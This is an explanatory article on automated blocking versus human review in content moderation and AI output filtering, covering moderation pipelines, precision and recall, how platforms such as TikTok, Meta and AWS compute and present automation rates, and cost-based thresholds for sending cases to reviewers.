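# Automated blocking and human review in AI content safety: how the automatic share is measured and what is left to people

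## What it means to block harmful content without a human

Content moderation means finding material that breaks the law or an online service's rules, then removing it, hiding it or limiting its spread. Social networks, video sites and marketplaces moderate what their users post, and AI companies now do something similar with what their models write. There is far too much material for people to read it all. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send the European Commission records of their decisions to restrict content or accounts. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion such records for a six-month period in 2026, and platforms had marked 43% of those decisions as fully automated.

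Autonomous blocking means that software stops or removes a harmful item without a person reviewing that item first. "Harmful" here means that the item breaks the service's rules, which often prohibit more than the law does. People still shape the result by writing the rules, labeling the examples used to train the software and setting the confidence score required for it to act.

### One post through the pipeline

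Large services usually run several checks in sequence, starting with those that use the fewest resources. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, spent two years in discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) sets out the typical order based on those talks: upload, matching against a database, publication, detection, review, appeal. Real services depart from this order, and some newer systems add a second, slower model before the human reviewer.

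The first check compares the video with known forbidden material. Software converts the video into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and searches a database for the same or a very similar hash. If it finds one, the video never appears. Software makes this decision alone, although in many cases a person once judged the original video. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) dates PhotoDNA, a hashing tool for images of child sexual abuse, to 2009, and matching still accounts for much of the detection in that area. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists in its *System Trust and Reporting* 15,079 reports that it sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018.

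Matching works less well on near copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. A screenshot of it, with a computer's menu bar along the top, makes the same false claim and should also be removed. Another version looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. A person sees the difference at once. Software that tolerates small changes may remove the true version too, while software that doesn't may miss the screenshot.

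The video in this example matches nothing, so it goes live, typically within seconds. At about the same time, a classifier scores how likely it is to break a given rule. A classifier is a model that has learned from human-labelled examples to sort items into categories. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. If the score is high enough for deletion, the software removes the video without a human. If it is very low, nothing happens. Scores in the uncertain range between those two thresholds, called the review band, lead to a further check.

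That check may be a slower and more capable model. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) presents such a design for video platforms that receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day, where running a large multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text) on every video would cost too much. A lightweight model filters out the videos it rates as low-risk, and the large model analyses only the rest. However, a harmful video that the lightweight model filters out never reaches the large one. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) proposes a longer chain for chat messages: fixed patterns, then a simple classifier, then a more powerful one, then a language model. Human moderators receive only the messages that even the language model cannot classify with confidence. Moving a case up a tier is called escalation, and a case can be escalated several times before any person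 is involved.

If the models' results are inconclusive, the video joins a queue for human review, along with items that users have reported. A reviewer watches the video, often with some context, and decides whether it breaks a rule and should come down. Reviewers can pass difficult cases to a more experienced colleague. The wait may be long, and many services leave the video up in the meantime, perhaps showing it to fewer people.

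The last step is the appeal, in which the uploader contests the removal, sometimes with an explanation. In the process Ofcom describes, a moderator reviews the decision and either upholds it or restores the video. On some services, the person who reported a video can also challenge a decision to leave it up. A service may restore posts without an appeal when it discovers that a faulty system has removed too many.

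A few services instead have human moderators screen everything before publication. Pornhub said in 2022 that it did this, and the children's app Lego Life does the same. Ofcom calls the practice relatively uncommon.

### Detection, decision and later review

Public statements about automation often confuse three events. In automatic detection, software finds the item, and a person may still decide what to do about it. In an automatic decision, software also imposes the restriction. In human review after the fact, a person examines a restriction already in force, because the user appealed or the service selected the case for an audit. Only an automatic decision counts as autonomous blocking. Later review can reverse the decision, but the original block was still automatic because software imposed it before the reviewer saw the post.

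The records that platforms file under the DSA list detection and decision separately. The form in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has one compulsory field for automated detection, answered yes or no, and another for automated decision, answered "fully", "partially" or "not automated". Every combination can occur, so a classifier may flag a post that a reviewer then removes. On Meta's platforms, a user may report a post and no person ever reads the report, because Meta lets its technology act on a reported item or leave it alone whenever the technology can analyse the content by itself.

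Many well-known figures measure only detection. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that, for most types of violation, technology found more than 90% of the content Meta acted on before anyone reported it. Meta adds that review teams decided some of those cases, so the share decided by software must be lower, but it can't be calculated from this figure.

Whether a flag leads to an automatic decision depends partly on staffing. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when fewer moderators could work, some services relied more on automatic removal. A classifier that produces the same scores in two months can therefore remove far more posts on its own in one of them, without having improved.

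### Posts and model replies

People have time to review a post on a platform because it can gather views for days. If a post would have circulated for a week, removing it after three hours still prevents most of the exposure. The post also remains on the company's servers after removal, so a reviewer can examine it and the service can restore it.

A chatbot's reply has one reader and takes seconds to write. If it contains instructions for a weapon, the damage is done once the user has read them, and no human reviewer could have stepped in before that. The company therefore has to leave the decision to software. The chatbot's model is trained to decline some requests, and a monitor, which is a separate model, reads the user's input or the reply and can cut the exchange short. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains how developers can distinguish the two. A refusal by the model arrives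 as ordinary text, whereas the reply ends with a special code when the monitor intervenes. Strictly speaking, only the monitor blocks content autonomously, because when the model declines, there is no harmful text to block.

A monitor has to be quick. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues point out that if a monitor checks only the finished reply, either the user sees the harmful text before the service withdraws it, or every user waits while the check runs. Their monitor checks the text as the model writes it, and it performed about as well as checks on whole replies after seeing, on average, the first 18% of the text.

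People come in later and mostly judge the account. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through its cloud, filters prompts and replies in real time. A second system looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review. AI models review the sample by default, human reviewers join "as necessary", and Microsoft may then limit the customer's access. For customers Microsoft has allowed to opt out of human review, any review is automated.

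The account also gives a reviewer more evidence than a single message does. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message can look harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations does not. Trained staff read flagged activity in that wider context, then dismiss the case, send it for closer investigation or ban the user. In rare cases the company notifies the police. Appeals have also shifted to accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. When a monitor wrongly blocks a single reply, the user will more likely rephrase the question than complain, so the company has less evidence of such mistakes than a platform gets from contested removals.

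### Four outcomes, and how to count them

A decision by software or a person to block or release an item has one of four outcomes. A correct block stops a harmful item, and a correct release lets a harmless one through. A false block stops a harmless item. A missed harm is a harmful item that gets through.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, contains examples of both errors. One model flagged a harmless remark in which a person disclosed something about themselves. Another failed to flag a statement, with no slur or swear word, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. This second model raised few false alarms, but that did not make it reliable.

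The table gives invented counts for a service that receives 100,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 300 (correct blocks) | 100 (false blocks) | 400 |
| Let through | 200 (missed harms) | 99,400 (correct releases) | 99,600 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Precision is the fraction of blocked items that broke the rules, here 300 of 400, or 75%. Recall is the fraction of rule-breaking items that the system caught, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Prevalence is the fraction of all items that is harmful, here 0.5%. Companies often measure prevalence by views instead of items, as Facebook does with its prevalence metric and YouTube with its "violative view rate". Measured this way, one missed video with a million views raises prevalence more than a thousand missed videos that nobody watched.

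Accuracy is the fraction of all decisions that were right. In the table it is 99,700 out of 100,000, or 99.7%, even though the system misses two harmful posts in five. A system that blocked nothing would be right about all 99,500 harmless posts and score 99.5%. If an improved system caught 400 of the 500 harmful posts but wrongly blocked 600 harmless ones, its accuracy would be 99.3%, lower than that of blocking nothing, although many people would prefer it for a grave enough harm. When harm is rare, accuracy depends mostly on how the system handles harmless posts. This matters for regulation. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a 2026 paper by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, notes that the DSA obliges platforms to disclose an indicator of accuracy without defining the term, and adds that platforms typically report precision.

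Rarity also drags down precision. If f is the fraction of harmless items that the system blocks by mistake, then

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + f × (1 − prevalence)).

In the table, f is about 0.1%. If only 50 of the 100,000 posts were harmful, the same system, with the same f and 60% recall, would catch 30 of them and still block about 100 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 75% to 23%. So even if a classifier can safely block spam without human review, it may not be safe to let it do the same for content a hundred times rarer.

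Raising a filter's precision tends to lower its recall, and vice versa. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before taking content down. Such a change normally reduces false blocks but lets more harmful content through.

People can estimate precision by checking a sample of what the system flagged, but to estimate recall they have to search a random sample of all content, including what the system did not flag. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimated both for Bluesky, a social network whose moderation service attaches labels to posts. Of the labelled posts checked, 83.7% were harmful, but the service had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful posts in the random sample. The precision figure alone would not have shown that the service was missing most harmful posts.

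### Why people remain in the process

Whether content breaks a rule often depends on context. Meta's *How review teams work* cites bullying, which depends on the relationship between two people, and racial slurs, which some members of the targeted group use about themselves with pride. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) separates easy cases from hard ones and reserves human effort for those that require subjective judgment. The line between easy and hard cases is likely to move as models improve.

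Automated systems also struggle with new kinds of harm. A hash database covers only content that someone has already identified, and a classifier trained on last year's scams may not recognise this year's. User reports and human investigators often have to supply the first examples.

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. It does not require human involvement in the original removal, so a platform can lawfully block a post automatically and involve staff only if the user complains.

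Finally, the software depends on human decisions for training and testing. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that each decision a reviewer makes helps train the company's systems. Human labels are also the usual standard for testing such systems. Both Bluesky figures depend on people having read the posts and judged which were harmful.

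## How the automatic share is calculated

The automatic share is the number of cases that software decided without a person, divided by the number of cases in a larger set that the company chooses. One month of moderation on one service can yield 99.96%, 85.7% or 78.9%, depending on which set the company uses.

### A million outputs

In a hypothetical month, an image generator produces 1,000,000 outputs, 2,000 of them harmful. A classifier blocks 1,500 outputs automatically, 1,350 of them harmful and 150 harmless. It holds back another 400 for reviewers, who block 250, all of them harmful, and release the rest. The classifier never flags the remaining 400 harmful outputs, so they reach users.

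| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Reviewers block | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Reviewers release | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| No flag | 400 | 997,700 | 998,100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The automatic share can be a share of all items, of flagged items or of blocks:

share of all items = (all items − items a person decided) / all items = 999,600 / 1,000,000 = 99.96%

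share of flagged items = automatic blocks / (automatic blocks + escalated items) = 1,500 / 1,900 = 78.9%

share of blocks = automatic blocks / (automatic blocks + human blocks) = 1,500 / 1,750 = 85.7%

The automatic share of all items is so high because people review only 400 of every million outputs. A service with no filter and no reviewers would score 100%, since no person would decide anything.

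The automatic share of flagged items depends on how wide the service makes its review band. If it sent reviewers another 1,000 doubtful outputs, the share would fall to 1,500 out of 2,900, or 51.7%, and the reviewers might well find some of the harmful outputs that now get through.

Platforms most often publish the share of blocks, usually as a percentage of removals made "without human review". It is easy to compile, because a company has a record of everything it removed. But it does not tell anyone how much of the harm the classifier caught. For that, the denominator has to be all harmful items, which makes the figure the classifier's recall:

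recall = harmful items the classifier blocked / all harmful items = 1,350 / 2,000 = 67.5%

Including the 250 that reviewers caught, the service stopped 1,600 harmful outputs, or 80% of the total. Software made 85.7% of the blocks, but a reader who takes this to mean that it caught 85.7% of the harmful outputs overestimates the classifier's catch rate by 18 percentage points.

### Taking the reviewers away

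If the company dismisses its reviewers and releases the 400 outputs it used to hold for them, the automatic share of blocks rises from 85.7% to 100%. The classifier has not improved and still makes 1,500 blocks, but these are now the only ones. The 250 harmful outputs that reviewers used to stop are also released, so the number reaching users rises from 400 to 650.

The company could instead let the software block all 400 doubtful outputs. The automatic share of blocks would again be 100%, but the results for users would be quite different.

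| | With reviewers | No reviewers, doubtful outputs released | No reviewers, doubtful outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic share of blocks | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Missed harm | 400 | 650 | 400 |
| False blocks | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The automatic share is A / (A + H), where A is the number of automatic blocks and H is the number of blocks by people. The formula does not include missed harm. Harm that people catch lowers the share because it is counted only in the denominator.

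So the share can rise for good or bad reasons, and its size doesn't indicate which. If a better classifier caught all 400 of the harmful outputs that now slip past, and the reviewers' work didn't change, the share would be 1,900 out of 2,150, or 88.4%. That is an increase of less than three points, compared with fourteen from dismissing the reviewers. If the classifier got worse and blocked 1,000 more harmless outputs, the share would be 2,500 out of 2,750, or 90.9%, because false blocks also count as automatic blocks. If the company hired investigators who found and blocked 200 of the 400 missed outputs, the share would drop to 76.9%.

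### TikTok's removals in the EU

TikTok's DSA reports include the share of removals made by software without human review. According to the trade news site Social Media Today, that share was 93.8% of about 112 million removals in the second half of 2025 and 94.1% of about 104 million in the first half of 2026.

In both cases, the denominator is the content that TikTok removed, although the wording sometimes suggests a larger one. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* reports that the company's systems "actioned 93.8% of all violating content without human review", which sounds like recall, the share of all violating content that the systems caught. Recall can't be calculated from removals alone, because they leave out the violating content that TikTok missed.

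The 112 million removals included videos, live streams, ads, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Global Dating Insights. The company's summary of its previous report, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), put removals in the first half of 2025 at 27.8 million. The total therefore quadrupled from one half-year to the next, and most of the increase probably came from comments.

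An overall share is a weighted average of the shares for each type of content:

overall share = (comments' fraction of removals × automatic share for comments) + (other content's fraction × automatic share for other content)

If removals of everything else stayed near 28 million, they made up a quarter of the new total and comments made up three quarters. An overall rate of 93.8% could then mean that software alone handled 98.4% of comment removals and 80% of other removals, or 93.4% and 95%. Adding comments may therefore have moved the published rate up or down by several points without any change in how TikTok handles videos.

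The automatic share rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.1%, even though software removed fewer items, about 98 million in the second half-year compared with about 105 million in the first. The share rose because removals involving a person fell by a larger proportion, from about 6.9 million to 6.1 million. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the later period, 64 more than half a year earlier but far fewer than the 6,354 of October 2024. A long-run fall in staff would tend to raise the automatic share even if the software did not change, but we can't tell from these totals how much of the rise it explains.

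Rates also vary between rules, which the overall rate doesn't show. According to Social Media Today, in the first half of 2025, before the count included comments, TikTok's automated systems detected 77% of youth safety violations and 90% of mental and behavioural health violations, up from 38% and 49% in 2023. These figures measure detection, so they don't show whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

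### TikTok's removals worldwide

TikTok also publishes quarterly worldwide figures for videos only. The counts below come from press summaries of its reports: Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, ARY News' *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, allAfrica's *Kenya*. The automatic share is a percentage of all the videos TikTok removed in the quarter.

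| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed automatically | Automatic share | Removed before any user report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87.0% | 99.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 97.4% | 99.5% |

TikTok's automatic share for videos worldwide rose from 89.3% in the second half of 2025 to 97.1% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, its share for all content in the EU rose only from 93.8% to 94.1%, so the EU figure went from being the higher of the two to the lower. The figures cover different territories and types of content, and the trend in "TikTok's automation rate" depends on which one is quoted.

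The jump in the automatic share at the start of 2026 has no obvious single cause. Removals outside the automatic count fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million in one quarter. Better software may have caught those videos before human reviewers did. TikTok may also have let software act at lower confidence, or given reviewers less work. The US service passed to a separate joint venture on January 22, 2026, which may have changed what the worldwide total includes. Each of these changes would raise the share, but only better software would clearly be an improvement.

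The numerator is also somewhat unclear. Lanka Business Online describes the automatic removals as videos "detected and taken down using automated detection technologies". In its report on the latest quarter, allAfrica writes in one paragraph that automated systems "detected" 97.4% of the violations and in another that they "detected and removed" the same percentage. If the figure covered only detection, human reviewers could have decided whether to remove some of those videos. TikTok's press service, quoted in 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*, attributes the removals to automated systems, which suggests the figure covers removal as well as detection.

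The EU's public database is clearer because it has separate fields for detection and decision. In one entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* for a TikTok video uploaded in May 2026, TikTok reports using automated measures for both. A person may still have confirmed what the software proposed.

The worldwide counts can't be converted into a share of all items either. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, and TikTok removed about 0.4% of them. To work out how many of the 42.2 billion no person reviewed, one would also need the number that people reviewed and left up. That number could be large, because TikTok may send videos to moderators just for having many views.

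### The proactive rate

The last column of the table is what platforms call the proactive rate. Its formula, from Meta's *Proactive rate*, is:

proactive rate = items found and acted on before any user reported them / all items acted on

The proactive rate has the same denominator as the share of blocks but, like other measures of detection, does not show whether software or a person made the decision. In the image-generator example, no user reports anything, so the proactive rate is 100%, even though reviewers made 250 of the 1,750 blocks. A removal can also be automatic without being proactive, if a user reports a post and software then removes it without human review. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, attributes the company's proactive action to both automated technology and human moderators.

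TikTok reported a proactive rate of 99.1% and an automatic share of 87.0% for the fourth quarter of 2025. So at least 12.1% of the removals, about 21 million videos, came before any user report but were not counted as automatic. Over the four quarters, the automatic share varied by more than ten points, while the proactive rate varied by less than half a point.

The proactive rate measures how much of the content a company removes was found by the company rather than reported by users. When Meta first published the rate for hate speech on Facebook, it was 23.6%, meaning that users had found most of what the company removed. By the time of Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), it was over 97%, a real change in who finds such posts. In the same article, Meta concedes that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and calls prevalence its most important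 metric. The rate also doesn't account for delay. A post that gets a million views over a month counts as a proactive success if Meta removes it before anyone reports it. The rate will also tend to rise if users stop reporting posts, perhaps because earlier reports led nowhere.

The automatic share can also change when a company changes how it counts. In its *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022* (2023), Meta warned of shifts in several areas after it changed how it calculated the share but not how it found violations. Its *Corrections and adjustments* gives the figures for the last two quarters of 2022 under both methods. Outsiders need both sets of figures to tell a change in counting from a change in detection.

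YouTube publishes a related figure, the share of removals that software flagged first. For comments, it was 99.5% in the third quarter of 2023. YouTube later fixed a bug that had left some comments out of that quarter's total, which raised the total from 842.8 million to 893.6 million but left the percentage at 99.5%.

### The few percent left to people

Companies that sell moderation software tend to use all items as the denominator. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers an image and video classifier called Rekognition. According to AWS's *Announcing Rekognition Custom Moderation*, customers' moderators need to review "typically 1–5% of the total volume", all of which the classifier has already flagged.

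If people decide on every flagged image, the software's share of blocks is zero. Its share of all items is still 95% to 99%, because unflagged items go through without human review. So the claim may be accurate even if humans make every removal.

AWS's *Metrics for evaluating content moderation in Amazon Rekognition* gives an example with 10,000 images, 50 of them unsafe. The classifier flags 45 of the unsafe images and 150 safe ones. Reviewers would see these 195 images, just under 2% of the volume, and release about three-quarters of them. They would never see the five unsafe images the classifier missed. If the customer removed the reviewers and let software block everything it flagged, the automatic share of blocks would be 100%, with a precision of 23%.

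AWS also advises customers to match the flag rate to their staff's capacity, so if reviewers can check 2% of daily content, the classifier should flag 2%. For a company that follows this advice, "people see only 2%" reflects its budget. The guide incorrectly defines the flag rate as the false positive rate plus recall, which in its own example would be 1.5% plus 90%. These can't be added because the first is a percentage of the safe images and the second a percentage of the unsafe ones. The correct flag rate in that example is 195 out of 10,000.

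Amazon's marketing uses the figure 95% for three different measures. AWS's product page, *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation*, advertises automatic flagging of "up to 95% of unsafe content", which is a claim about recall. AWS's *Streamline Content Moderation Operations* says that teams can reclaim up to 95% of the time they spend on manual moderation. On the same page, the gaming company Mobisocial reports a 95% cut in the amount of content its staff review by hand. Savings in time and volume can differ widely. If staff review only 5% of the former volume but each remaining case takes four times as long, they save 80% of their time. The fashion retailer ZOZO, another customer, reports a cut in manual review of up to 40%. Such savings depend on how much people reviewed beforehand, so they are a poor guide to what a new customer would save.

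The words "up to" and "typically" heavily qualify these claims. Amazon is more cautious in its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, which state that the service is not an exhaustive filter and recommend that customers measure its accuracy on their own data.

### Block rates on a test set

AI companies often report how a system performs on a fixed collection of harmful prompts:

test-set block rate = harmful test prompts blocked / all harmful test prompts

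This is recall on the test prompts, and OpenAI's 98.7% for one of its monitors is an example. Recall comes closer to measuring protection than any automatic share does, because missed harm lowers it. It is a better guide to real use when the test prompts resemble what users send. If the image generator's owner tested its classifier only on blatant requests, the result could be far above the 67.5% it achieves on real traffic.

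A test of only harmful prompts also can't reveal false blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Adding harmless prompts helps, but their proportion matters because precision depends on how rare harm is. The AWS classifier's precision of 23% would rise to 98% on a test with 50 unsafe and 50 safe images. AWS therefore recommends testing on a random sample of the images the customer wants to moderate.

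### What counts as one case

Even after a company has named its denominator, it has to decide what counts as a single case. If a reviewer bans a spammer with 500 videos, the company could log one human decision about an account or 500 human removals of videos. If software deletes the videos and the company logs the deletions as automatic, all 500 count in the numerator, although a person made the only decision. YouTube changed a rule of this sort in 2025 and now counts a terminated channel once per reporting period, even if the channel committed several violations.

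Copies raise a similar problem. Suppose a moderator judges one video to be terrorist propaganda and hash matching then removes 9,999 copies. The automatic share is 99.99% if every item is counted separately, but zero if they are all counted as one video, because a person judged that video. Both counts are defensible, but only the first would help a company promote its automation.

Spam has the largest effect on the automatic share, because there is so much of it and software handles it easily. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 6.2 billion fake likes. If it had counted them with the 188.3 million videos it removed, and software had removed all the likes, the automatic share would have been 99.9% instead of 97.4%. YouTube mistakenly included removals of spam likes and dislikes in its totals for removed comments in 2018. It also found automated copyright removals in its video totals.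 Excluding such removals from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the automatic share, because people found a larger proportion of the remaining cases.

Spam can also dominate the combined automatic share. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook's spam removals were 730 million for the end of 2024, before falling steeply. Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the quarter under discussion. In a hypothetical quarter with both totals, if software alone removed 99% of the spam and half of the hateful posts, the combined share would be 98.8%. If people removed all of the hateful posts instead, it would fall only to 98.5%.

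The automatic share also depends on which action a platform takes. TikTok's comment removals fell significantly worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025 because the company had begun demoting potentially offensive comments instead of removing them. Any rate based on removals excludes demoted comments, even if software made the decision.

TikTok reinstated 8.95 million videos in the third quarter of 2025. If they were all removed in that same quarter, subtracting them from the removals would lower the automatic share from 91.2% to 90.8% if software had removed them all, or raise it to 95.4% if people had. Without a breakdown of how many reinstated videos were removed by software and how many by people, nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer.

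All of these rates give every item equal weight. Weighting by views would reflect the fact that a video nobody watched did little harm, but it would also give zero weight to nearly all of TikTok's automatic removals. TikTok says in its California filing that in 2024 it took down over 96% of automatically removed content before anyone had viewed it. The fair weight would be the views each video would have had if it had stayed up, and no one can observe those. Missed harm can be weighted by actual views because they have already happened, and Meta's *prevalence metric* does this. YouTube takes a simpler approach and sorts its removed videos into bands by view count, from no views to more than 10,000.

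Weighting outputs by severity can change the result even more. Suppose that 100 of the image generator's 2,000 harmful outputs are severe and the other 1,900 mild, and that the classifier catches 1,340 of the mild ones but only 10 of the severe ones. Its recall is still 67.5%. If one severe output counts as much as 50 mild ones, the weighted recall is (1,340 + 500) / (1,900 + 5,000), or 26.7%. People will disagree about the right weight, so separate figures for each category of harm are usually more informative than a weighted total.

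### When a person checks later

TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. A removal by software is still automatic if a person examines it a week later, but "no human review" no longer describes it well. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* words the claim more carefully than most summaries, as action "without prior human review", so a later check does not change the automatic share.

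A stricter definition of the automatic share counts only blocks that no person ever reviewed, so later reviews lower it. Suppose reviewers at the image-generation company later examine 150 of the 1,500 automatic blocks, some on appeal and some for an audit. The share then falls from 85.7% to 77.1%, or 1,350 of 1,750 blocks. A company could raise this figure by abolishing its audits and ignoring appeals, so it is better to report later reviews separately, along with how the company selected the cases. Without the word "prior", "no human review" is ambiguous because it could mean either that no one reviewed a block beforehand or that no one ever did.

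### What to state beside the rate

A company that publishes an automatic rate should give at least the numerator and denominator as counts, the period and types of content they cover, and what counts as one item, including how spam and copies are counted. It should say whether software made the decision or only found the item, and whether "no review" means none before the block or none at any time. It should also report the number of false blocks and an estimate of missed harm, since neither can be worked out from the rate. If the method has changed since the last report, the company should give the figure under both methods.

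The image generator's owner could report this in a few sentences: "In March our service produced 1,000,000 images. We blocked 1,750 of them, counting every copy separately. Software made 1,500 of those blocks (85.7%) before any person had seen the image. We estimate from later checks that 150 of those 1,500 images were harmless. We also estimate, from a random sample of released images, that about 400 harmful ones got through."

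## How cases are divided between machine and reviewer

The automatic share depends partly on how wide a range of scores a company sends to reviewers. The company can set the limits of that range by trial and error, or to suit the number of reviewers it employs. It can also calculate them from the cost of a review and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Two thresholds from three costs

Suppose a classifier gives each item a probability p of being harmful, and the service can release the item, block it or send it to a reviewer. A review costs r, a false block costs f and a missed harm costs m. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

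release = p × m

block = (1 − p) × f

review = r

Blocking costs less than a review if (1 − p) × f is smaller than r, that is, if p is above 1 − r/f. Releasing costs less than a review if p × m is smaller than r, that is, if p is below r/m. The service should therefore block above 1 − r/f, release below r/m and review everything in between.

If a review costs 1, a false block 10 and a missed harm 50, the thresholds are 1/50 = 0.02 and 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. An item with p = 0.5 would cost 25 on average to release and 5 to block, so a review is cheaper than either. At p = 0.95, blocking costs 0.5 on average, which is less than a review, even though one in twenty such blocks is a mistake. Some mistakes remain at both ends of the scale because preventing them would cost more than they do.

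Without reviewers, the service would need only one threshold, f / (f + m), or 0.17 in this example. A review is most valuable for an item with exactly that score, because either automatic action would cost 8.3 on average. If a review cost more than 8.3, no score would justify one, and software should decide every case.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the costs need not be measured in money. The ratios are still hard to estimate because there is no standard way to compare the harm of a missed threat with that of a wrongly deleted wedding video. A company that picks its thresholds by feel is still choosing ratios, even if it never calculates them.

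### Fallible reviewers and capped hours

Real reviewers make mistakes, and this adds to the cost of a review. If they release a fraction a of the harmful items they see and block a fraction b of the harmless ones, then

review = r + p × a × m + (1 − p) × b × f

If the reviewer error rates a and b are both 10%, the review band shrinks from 0.02–0.90 to about 0.04–0.57, with most of the change at the upper limit. For an item with p = 0.7, automatic blocking has an expected loss of 3. Review has an expected loss of 4.8, mainly because the reviewer may let a harmful item through, which carries a loss of 50. The calculation assumes that reviewers err equally often at every score and ignore the score when deciding. A later section covers their actual error rates.

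Reviewers' hours are usually limited as well. If more cases fall in the band than people can handle, the service should send them the cases where review helps most, which are those where even the better automatic action has a high expected loss. It can do this by raising r in the formulas until the band is narrow enough. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a cap on the number of cases passed on leads to the same form of rule as a fixed penalty per case.

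| Change to the example | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1, f = 10, m = 50, reviewers always right) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Missed harm costs 500 | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| False block costs 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Review costs 4, or reviewers are scarce enough to have the same effect | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Reviewers wrong in 10% of cases | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The fourth row shows why a staff cut raises the automatic share. Software now blocks the items between 0.60 and 0.90 and releases those between 0.02 and 0.08, with less certainty than the company would accept if it had more reviewers.

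### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer, called rejection, is older than content moderation. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in machines that read printed characters. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then set out the best rejection rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, the machine declines to answer whenever the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from declining.

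If both kinds of error cost 1 and a rejection costs c, the thresholds are c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers only if the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Moderation needs a formula that allows unequal error costs, because a missed harm and a false block rarely cost the same. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a general formula of this kind to decide whether a robot should carry out, question or refuse an instruction. With the costs defined above, that formula gives thresholds of r/m and 1 − r/f.

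Selective classification deals with the same choice without setting a penalty for abstaining. It measures coverage, the fraction of all cases that the machine decides (the automatic share), and selective risk, the average loss from its mistakes on those cases. The image generator's software in the last section decided 999,600 cases, a coverage of 99.96%, and got 550 of them wrong. A company can fix the risk it will tolerate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues showed that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, so the choice depends mostly on which number a company finds easier to defend. A company that sets a target for its automatic share fixes the coverage without setting a limit on the risk.

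In both theories, a rejected case incurs a fixed penalty and is not considered further. In moderation, a person must then decide the case, and that person is better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed an alternative called learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is uncertain about a rare, unpigmented form. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should classify them despite its uncertainty. They also showed that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every item.

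Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer to a person who is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier gives a post an 80% chance of being harmless and reviewers judge such posts correctly 75% of the time, the classifier should decide. They also gave a method for training the classifier together with the component that assigns cases, so that the classifier can specialise in cases that people find hard.

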